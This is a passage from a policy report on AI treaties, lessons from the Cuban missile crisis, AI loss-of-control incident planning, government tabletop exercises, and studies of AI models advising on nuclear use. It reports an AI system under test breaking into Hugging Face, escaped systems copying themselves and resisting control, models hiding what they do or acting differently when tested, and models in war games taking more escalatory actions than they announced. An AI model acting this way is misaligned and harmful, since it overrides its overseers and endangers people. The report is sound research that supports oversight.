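Others fear that chip tracking would lead to a surveillance state. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the main direct effect would probably be to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of computing power falls 30 percent a year. This reply is stronger for Plan A than for MIRI's draft, which would monitor researchers' jobs and forbid some teaching.

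Some readers who responded to the AI Futures Project's announcement think Plan A allows too much. One argued that limits on giant data centres will not prevent extinction while researchers remain free to publish more efficient methods, and wanted secrecy rules like those for military radar. Another warned that if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient method and kept it secret, each could use it without the other knowing.

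Another suggestion was to restrict the supply of chips severely, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms and might gain 15 to 30 years. This looks more practical than policing ideas because inspectors can count chips. It would also slow the growth in compute that makes a pause less stable. However, it would sacrifice more of AI's benefits, since hospitals and businesses would have less AI to use.

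One of Plan A's authors replied that a much longer halt, which the project calls Plan S, was a serious proposal and "might even be better". The *Executive summary* argues against it, saying that a permanent pause would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment in world politics, and that a longer pause would give a secret project more time to succeed.

### How an agreement would end

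An AI treaty needs a way to end, because its limits hold back useful as well as dangerous technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets out criteria for deciding when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit terms mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

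MIRI's draft would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. It suggests signs to look for, such as expert consensus and a record of solving safety problems over several years, but leaves the details open. Finke explains why precise conditions are hard to write. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it could arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. If the treaty could end only after a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause one.

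Safety tests can mislead too. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If treaty members had relied on the first trial, they could have lifted the treaty's limits too soon.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This avoids a long argument at the start, but a country that wants to resume the race would have a strong position at the deadline because it could refuse to extend the treaty. Five years is also more than three times the length of a pause in Gan's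 main example.

A member could leave sooner by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice in most of the agreements for which Finke has data. Finke bases the figure on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a data centre once it had enough chips to catch up with the leaders. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the treaty while an outsider caught up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

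MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal because it treats the departing country as the danger. During that year, the country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government that had decided to race to build advanced AI would be unlikely to cooperate, and North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a withdrawal clause can do to stop such a government. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A country that left the treaty would then lose its computing power. Both options would need controls that the country holding the chips could not remove, and a government would have to give its main rival the power to shut down much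 of its economy.

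## Past crises and what leaders would need in an AI crisis

If an AI treaty collapsed and a threat of sabotage failed to stop a rival, leaders would have to keep the resulting confrontation from turning into a war, probably with poor information. The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of leaders doing this, because governments have since released many of their records and former officials from Washington, Moscow and Havana have met to compare memories.

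### Thirteen days in 1962

Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October. All the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the missiles and then invade Cuba, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. In a memorandum that week, CIA director John McCone proposed giving the Soviets 24 hours to start removing the missiles and then, if they did nothing, launching "a massive surprise strike". Instead, about 15 advisers argued in secret for five or six days, and many of them changed their minds. In a television and radio interview that December (1962), Kennedy said he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours.

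The extra days gave Kennedy time to find out what an air strike could achieve. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who led the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, admitted that it would probably miss some of the known missiles. The blockade left Kennedy able to order a strike later. An invasion was also more dangerous than Kennedy and his advisers knew, because the Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons as well. American veterans of the crisis learned this only in 1992, at a conference in Havana. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, recounts in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, interrupted the translator to make sure he had heard correctly.

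Messages between the two leaders were dangerously slow. On 26 October a messenger brought the US embassy in Moscow a letter in which Khrushchev (1962) outlined a deal under which the Soviet Union would end its military presence in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The full text reached the White House about eleven and a half hours later, judging by the times on the State Department's copy. The next day a second message arrived, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. By 28 October the leaders were relying on public broadcasts. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal by radio, and Kennedy replied before he had received the official text.

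A private bargain ended the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 27 October, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center, but that this could not be part of any public settlement. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the trade in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, saying it could do "irreparable harm to my political career". The president had also prepared a fallback in which the UN secretary-general would publicly propose the trade and the president would accept it.

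Secrecy let Kennedy make a concession he would have struggled to defend in public, but it also misled later leaders about what had worked. The White House encouraged people to believe that toughness alone had made Khrushchev back down. Letters described in Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) indicate that Kennedy even gave a magazine an anonymous attack on the UN ambassador who had recommended the missile trade. Blanton considers the crisis the most misused historical analogy in American foreign policy.

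A secret deal to stop an AI project would also be much harder to verify than the deal to remove the missiles from Turkey. The missiles left in April 1963, and Soviet officials could check that they had. Inspectors and monitoring equipment could confirm that an AI project had stopped, but they would also make the deal hard to keep secret.

### What the leaders did not control

On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia. McNamara heard about it 101 minutes after it entered Soviet airspace, according to HistoryNet. The fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba the same day, killing the pilot.

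That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, had to surface to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew just above it with searchlights on and fired past it, while destroyers cut across its path. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started, ordered a dive and called for the crew to ready the torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed Savitsky long enough for a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, to see that the Americans were only signalling and calm the captain. The National Security Archive (2022) pieced this account together from the crew's recollections. The details are uncertain because Arkhipov was the only surviving witness to the exchange and avoided the subject of nuclear weapons.

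Files released by the National Security Archive in 2012 show that senior Pentagon officials were working around the clock to prevent an accidental clash, but they could not have prevented this one because Washington did not know about the torpedo.

Blanton concludes that the idea of crisis management is "illusory", and McNamara came to favour preventing crises over managing them. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of recent scholarship, reports that historians increasingly describe the outcome as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. "Illusory" goes too far, because an air strike in the first two days would probably have been much more dangerous than the blockade. But the leaders' good judgement was enough only because nothing worse happened on the submarines and aircraft they could not supervise. One lucky escape is also weak evidence about the odds in another crisis.

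### The hotline, the navies and a false alarm

The direct line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 cut the time to send a message from hours to minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments chose a teleprinter over a telephone because they worried that leaders would depend on hurried translation if they spoke, whereas a written message gave them time to read and think before replying. During the Six-Day War of 1967, they used the line almost two dozen times, partly so that the Soviet Union would not misread American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

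A hotline helps only if the other side answers. North Korea ignored South Korean calls for almost two years from February 2016. The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998, but Chinese officials have sometimes been unavailable when tensions were highest. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. A government may refuse to answer because it has not yet decided what to say, or because it thinks answering would reward bad behaviour. A hotline for AI incidents would not remove either reason.

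The American and Soviet navies had more success with routine contact. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, passes complaints through naval attachés and meets the other annually to review incidents, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement didn't prevent every dangerous encounter. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating it six times in eight days, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). But the US Navy was still holding the meetings with Russia in 2017, after many more ambitious agreements had collapsed. AI engineers from rival countries could review accidents in a similar way,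 without having to settle which country should lead the world.

In September 1983, one Soviet officer slowed events down during a false alarm. A new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had trained to expect an all-out attack and thought five missiles too few. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm but could not be sure he was right until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed, according to the National Security Archive. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. Other officers might still have stopped a launch if Petrov had reported an attack, so the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is an exaggeration.

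### Whether AI would leave the same chances

Leaders survived these crises partly because they had time to deliberate, faced a known opponent who wanted to live, mostly controlled their own forces and could talk to the other side. An AI crisis could remove any of these conditions.

Kennedy had nearly a week to decide how to respond because the missiles in Cuba were not all ready and Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found them. An escaped AI system could copy itself to other computers while officials were still arranging a meeting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. If a company found the problem first, leaders would also lose whatever time the company took to tell them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, gives developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident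 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise they have 15 days, which is longer than the whole period from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw the missiles.

When the attacker is unknown, leaders may spend the available time working out whom to call. In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Berlinski writes in *The Thought* that OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened, that the two companies took days to trace it to the system, and that many experts at first suspected a foreign government. The damage was limited. But if the target had been a Chinese military network, Chinese leaders might have spent those days preparing to retaliate against the United States.

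The bargain of 1962 depended on the Soviets wanting "to live" and having no wish to destroy the United States, as Khrushchev wrote in his letter of 26 October. Nobody knows whether an escaped AI system would value its own survival or keep a bargain. Gruetzemacher suggests that strong defences could deter such a system by making a takeover harder to plan. That is possible, but it assumes that the system would weigh its chances much as a cautious general would, and this assumption would not hold in an accident involving many simple systems. If the attacker were unknown, leaders would have no one to offer a bargain to. If a company held the key facts, a rival government would have to decide whether to believe a president who was repeating the company's account.

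Leaders did not fully control their own forces in 1962, but Khrushchev could at least order his commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval. A president could not give such an order to an AI system that had escaped human control. If the system was still on a company's computers, the president would need either legal authority or the company's cooperation to shut it down. If no one knew who was responsible for an attack, a government that truthfully denied ordering it might still be unable to prove that its AI had not carried it out.

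Communication is the condition most likely to survive in an AI crisis, and it matters most when the attacker is unknown. Two governments can tell each other that they are investigating and share technical records before either retaliates. But a guilty government would deny responsibility too, and an AI system able to break into communications might forge messages from either side. If a company had the evidence, its engineers would need to join these talks quickly.

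Losing control of an AI system could therefore create two crises at once, one between people and the system and another between governments that suspect each other. Hotlines and private bargains could keep two nuclear powers from fighting over the system and make it easier for them to shut it down together, but these tools can't contain the system.

### Preparing before the crisis

Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest scenarios that could follow. They want leaders to prepare for AI crises without waiting to agree on how fast the technology will advance. This is sensible because planning takes few resources compared with the decisions it informs, and officials who doubt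 the extreme scenarios can still want a plan for them.

Officials would first need to agree on what counts as an emergency. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also disagreed about the warning signs, and models may behave differently in tests than in use.

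*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a graded warning scale. At level 3, several deployed systems misbehave in the same way. Level 4 includes measurable harm or signs that a system is strategically hiding what it does. At level 5, human controls have broken down and corrections no longer work. A government that waited for level 5 would act too late, so the important decision is what to do at levels 3 and 4. The scale also relies heavily on incidents in deployed systems, but the system that broke into Hugging Face was still under development. Governments would need reports from inside laboratories to catch such a case early.

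Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents, protect employees who report dangers and track large amounts of computing power. These measures would make governments less dependent on what companies choose to reveal. Leaders would also need their own technical advisers. Kennedy could ask General Sweeney what an air strike would miss, but in an AI crisis the people who best understood the system might work for the company that had lost control of it. Government experts would need access to the most advanced systems beforehand, since they could hardly learn how one worked during an emergency.

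Legal authority is another gap. The Center for a New American Security (2025) found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the power to act in an AI incident. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 goes further by listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but listing these incidents does not make a government able to stop them. The authority needed also depends on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which a system deliberately resists control.

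| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to a system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, steps that need human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI used against it |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, loss of access to computing power, coordinated international action |
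| Highest | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnection of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of electricity and production, even at catastrophic cost |

Even after a hostile AI system was stopped, dormant copies might remain on ordinary devices. If officials restored the networks before removing them, the emergency would begin again. The most drastic shutdown measures could also kill many people, because hospitals and food supplies depend on electricity. Gruetzemacher therefore prioritizes stockpiles, backup power and other protections that would make a shutdown survivable. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they expected the harm to be manageable.

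Gruetzemacher mostly leaves international politics aside, but notes that governments may have to work together or violate another country's sovereignty. If an American AI system spread to Chinese data centres, an American attempt to disable those data centres could look like the sabotage that Chinese planners already fear. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on who may switch off what, and on how each would confirm that the other had done so.

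Leaders would also need a way to communicate that did not depend on networks an AI system might have compromised. Older methods such as couriers, separate radio links and printed codes would help because, although slow, they are hard to forge at a distance. Other arrangements could draw on existing bodies. For example, Chatham House proposes extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to cover financial shocks caused by AI, so that officials could use them without first negotiating a treaty.

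### How much to decide in advance

Deciding in advance saves time, but it can also remove the kind of pause in which Kennedy's advisers changed their minds and Petrov had doubts. McCone's 24-hour ultimatum would have been quick and easy to carry out, but it would have committed Kennedy to a strike before he knew that a strike would probably leave some missiles intact.

Gruetzemacher proposes automating the response to accidents, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading in a crash and reactors do when they shut themselves down, but having people decide each step against a hostile system. The distinction is useful, but in the first hours people may not know whether they face an accident or a hostile system. The consequences of a wrong decision are probably a better guide to what to automate. A company can restart a training run that it stopped by mistake, but a government can't undo a missile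 strike on a foreign data centre.

Automatic shutdowns would still need to be reliable. If 1,000 data centres had cut-off switches and each switch went off wrongly once every ten years, there would be 100 needless shutdowns a year, and operators would soon want to disable the switches. If each switch acted only when a second, independent check confirmed the alarm, and that check wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a hundred, there would be about one needless shutdown a year. Petrov had ground radar as a second check. But an additional check takes time and may miss a real emergency.

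Even a reversible shutdown can do damage when other systems depend on the one that stops. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI agents are entering systems so closely connected that people have little time to notice and correct an error. Hospitals and power companies that relied on a shared AI service would need a way to keep working without it. Otherwise officials might hesitate to stop the service, or a shutdown prompted by a false alarm might cause the disaster they were trying to prevent.

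When making decisions that involve a rival, leaders should try to gain time rather than act faster. In a book on AI discussed in Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher urge the major powers to agree on ways of "maximizing decision time" in a crisis. Two governments could, for example, promise to pause their most dangerous AI work for 72 hours after a serious incident and hold off retaliating while their experts compared evidence. Such a promise would be hard to keep if either side thought three days could decide the race. It would be easier to believe if they had already tried it during smaller incidents. Officials can practise both the pause and the shutdown in exercises like RAND's.

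### The danger of emergency powers

A president could abuse the authority to halt AI systems by using it to punish a company, shut down a service that critics rely on or take control of a powerful system before an election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, apparently to punish the company.

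More generally, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on possible AI disasters, argues that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies may reduce some dangers but also concentrates power. More openness and wider access would help prevent that concentration, but according to the essay, neither extreme is likely to work well.

A law that lets officials switch a system off gives a would-be autocrat less power than one that lets them seize it and use it. Lawmakers could allow a shutdown for a few days on the government's word alone, then require a court or legislature to see the evidence before it continued. This would leave time to contain an accident but make it harder to keep a political opponent offline for months. It would not stop a leader who ignored the courts, and judges might defer to the government if the evidence was secret and few outsiders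 could understand it.

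## What exercises with officials and AI models found

Researchers have staged imaginary AI crises to see how leaders might respond. In some, current and former officials decide what to do. In others, AI models play the leaders, which gives a rough idea of the advice real leaders might get from such models.

### How RAND's exercises work

RAND runs a large series of exercises called "Day After AGI", on the assumption that American AI policy will develop mainly in response to crises. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and don't have to prepare. They usually play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which is made up of the president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss options from their imaginary staffs and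 recommend a course to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. Afterwards, RAND's analysts go through the notes to find the questions that divided the players and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

By October 2025 RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a member of the team. That is about 700 player slots, though some people may have played more than once. In one of the scenarios, Cyber Surprise, China takes the lead in AI-enabled cyber power. A separate RAND game, Breakwater, deals with instability between the United States and China.

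### An attack by an unknown enemy

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, starting in spring 2025, of an exercise about loss of control. In the scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Other countries suffer similar attacks, and American intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible.

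Players spent much of the first turn on the question of who was responsible for the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was an AI system outside anyone's control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

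Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. This is dangerous because the pressure to act would be strongest when leaders knew least about who was attacking. Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

A week later in the story, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows their goals. In all four runs, players now said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, and that a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand would help. They now saw China as a partner rather than a suspect, but they didn't trust it and also wanted ways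 to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the emergency.

Players wanted to strike the agents themselves, and suggested options from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. But they did not know which would work, and many thought an effective response might already be nearly impossible. Threats and bargaining were no easier, because players could not tell what such an opponent might fear or accept, so they asked for a psychological analysis of the agents.

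Even after learning that AI was the attacker, some players in every run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing development during the attack. They may be right about cyberdefence, but a rival government could easily see continued development as racing under cover of an emergency.

The scenario makes identifying the attacker too easy, because players receive a confirmed answer after a week. The much smaller attack on Hugging Face took days to trace, and neither company involved had to convince a hostile government of what it had found.

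### A race against China

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, American spies report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. According to Predd and colleagues, the players also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently. Some expected a first-mover advantage, so they wanted a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass the government's usual procedures.

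Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended holding back China's AI or speeding up America's. Players often proposed helping American companies through more investment and looser energy regulation, and some proposed giving them access to classified data. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

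This division fits bargaining theory, since the players received the same scenario but expected different shifts in power. But the exercise can't show which belief came first. Players who already distrusted China may have been quicker to accept that second place would be disastrous.

In every run of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to work with China once AI agents had killed people and were spreading through the world's networks. Players who faced a danger that was still hypothetical were divided. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to negotiate a pause, because a treaty to prevent such a disaster would have to be agreed before any attack.

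### An engineered virus and a national champion

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published set of exercises, which had ten runs and 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

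Players disagreed about whether AI strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, and about what should trigger deterrence or escalation. The last question is difficult because the virus in the scenario escaped by accident, so there was no decision to attack that a threat could have deterred.

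European officials faced a different problem because their own government had paid for the AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against its developer would mean admitting a failure and damaging a company that the state regards as a strategic asset.

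In the second turn, the developer of an equally capable rival model with few safety constraints has released it for anyone to download. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it had no such leverage over the new model. The officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had set a threshold in advance.

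CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a longer, full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on that exercise, recommends that governments immediately start assessing the most challenging scenarios. At the Munich Security Conference the same year, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise on AI and biology for senior figures from several countries. NTI (2025) considers existing institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention too slow and too poorly equipped for the problem.

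### What the players lacked

| Exercise | Runs | What players most wanted to have |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A way to judge claims about AGI, rules for working with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Surveillance and early warning of biological threats |
| European exercises | 3 | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, independent tests of AI models, international arrangements that work quickly |

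The most consistent gap was that governments could not judge an AI system without its developer's help. In Two Moonshots, the company that claimed to have reached AGI was also the one asking for support. The European officials had to rely on the developer's account of FlowGPT's risks. American players facing the AI agents noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so even a government team would probably need help from the laboratories.

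Players in Robot Insurgency also found that they had no list of the most vulnerable systems, and they were not sure that the government could shut down robots and vehicles selectively. Many of the machines might come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would also need. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to arrange a shutdown.

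These findings deserve some trust because officials in several countries ran into similar problems, but they are not fully independent because the European exercises also used RAND's method. In this method, analysts look for gaps by searching the notes for capabilities and plans that players wanted. Players who are told about an unprecedented attack and asked what would help will think of something, but it may not be practical. RAND plans to test some of the ideas by giving them to players in later runs.

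The exercises are much weaker evidence of what leaders would choose in a real crisis. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The published findings describe what "many participants" wanted without giving votes, so they can't support an estimate of how often a real committee would strike or negotiate. The researchers also wrote the scenarios and deliberately emphasised loss of control, so players could be expected to take that danger seriously.

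Nobody in the Robot Insurgency exercise played the Chinese government, so the American players could decide to call Beijing without finding out whether anyone there would answer. Chinese officials have declined such calls in real crises. The exercise also lasted only two hours, and the players did not have to live with the results of their decisions. A player who recommended mobilising against China would not have to face sailors' families, or voters if the recommendation was wrong.

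In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran *Red Kraken*, an exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This gives players an opponent that responds to their moves, but past hacking is a poor guide to how China's leaders would behave if they feared a war.

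### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Researchers have also had AI models play the opposing sides in simulated conflicts. In studies from 2024, most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear war. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than human experts. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in those studies.

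In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

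In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones aimed at military targets. At least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing badly. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

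All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini deliberately launched one. GPT-5.2 launched two, but only because the simulation included random accidents that could make an action more extreme. Both accidents led to all-out attacks because GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very aggressive action short of all-out war. Payne told the side that had the accident about it, but the opponent saw only the attack.

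The models behaved very differently. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once a confrontation approached nuclear use, it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of its actions. Gemini was erratic throughout. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of an all-out strike.

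GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change in its behavior. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat. Gemini based this prediction on how GPT-5.2 had behaved earlier, when it still had time to recover from a bad position.

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's rules probably explain much of this absence. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the models could not have reached a deal like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

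The instructions also encouraged aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take large risks, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. When the models argued for acting before an opportunity passed, they were partly repeating what Payne had told them, though he treats these arguments as support for theories of war between rising and declining powers. Payne replies that the three models behaved differently with identical instructions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that they would use nuclear weapons so often under other rules.

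The effect of deadlines is probably the result that matters most for AI. GPT-5.2's caution in other games did not predict how it would act when it was running out of turns. Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios' content, and players in a game face no consequences after the last turn. But a government that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance within months would also believe it had little time left to act.

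### How the question changes the answer

Later work asked models for advice instead of having them play a whole crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They changed the country that needed advice and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 versions of the questions. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

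In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

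This seems far calmer than Payne's games, but part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in a long crisis. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. That is still less than half the rate Payne found, and his scoring rules probably account for much of the remaining gap. But a small risk in each piece of advice can add up to a large one if leaders ask for advice throughout a crisis.

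The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked the same questions five times with the options in a different order, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of the escalation cases. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country they advised was North Korea. Three recommended them more often when the question described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

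Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt included the fact that the country's leaders expected to win. The table shows how often two of the models recommended a nuclear strike in 30 attempts for each combination.

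| Position of the country seeking advice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Japanese | GPT-5.2 in English | GPT-5.2 in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with its opponent | 93% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| Certain to win anyway | 40% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

In Touchent's contest, GPT-5.2 almost always recommended a strike, even when its side was certain to win without one. It had been the most cautious model in Payne's games without a deadline. Both results may be accurate, because Touchent's contest was in its final round and carried no risk of retaliation. They show that a model's good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

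Claude's advice depended more on the language it reasoned in than on the language of the question. Touchent repeated the test in which victory was certain, asking the question in English and telling Claude which language to write its analysis in. Claude recommended a strike 93 percent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Without that instruction, it had recommended a strike 40 percent of the time when asked in English. Asking for a full written analysis, which a president's staff would consider good practice, apparently made the advice much more aggressive.

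The reason may involve moral language. In the original English test, Claude recommended a strike in one of the 13 answers that used moral language, such as mentioning civilians, and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. The question didn't mention any people. The pattern doesn't prove that moral language caused the restraint, but it suggests that a briefing written only in terms of targets and advantage could leave out something that affects the answer.

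### Taking advice from AI in a crisis

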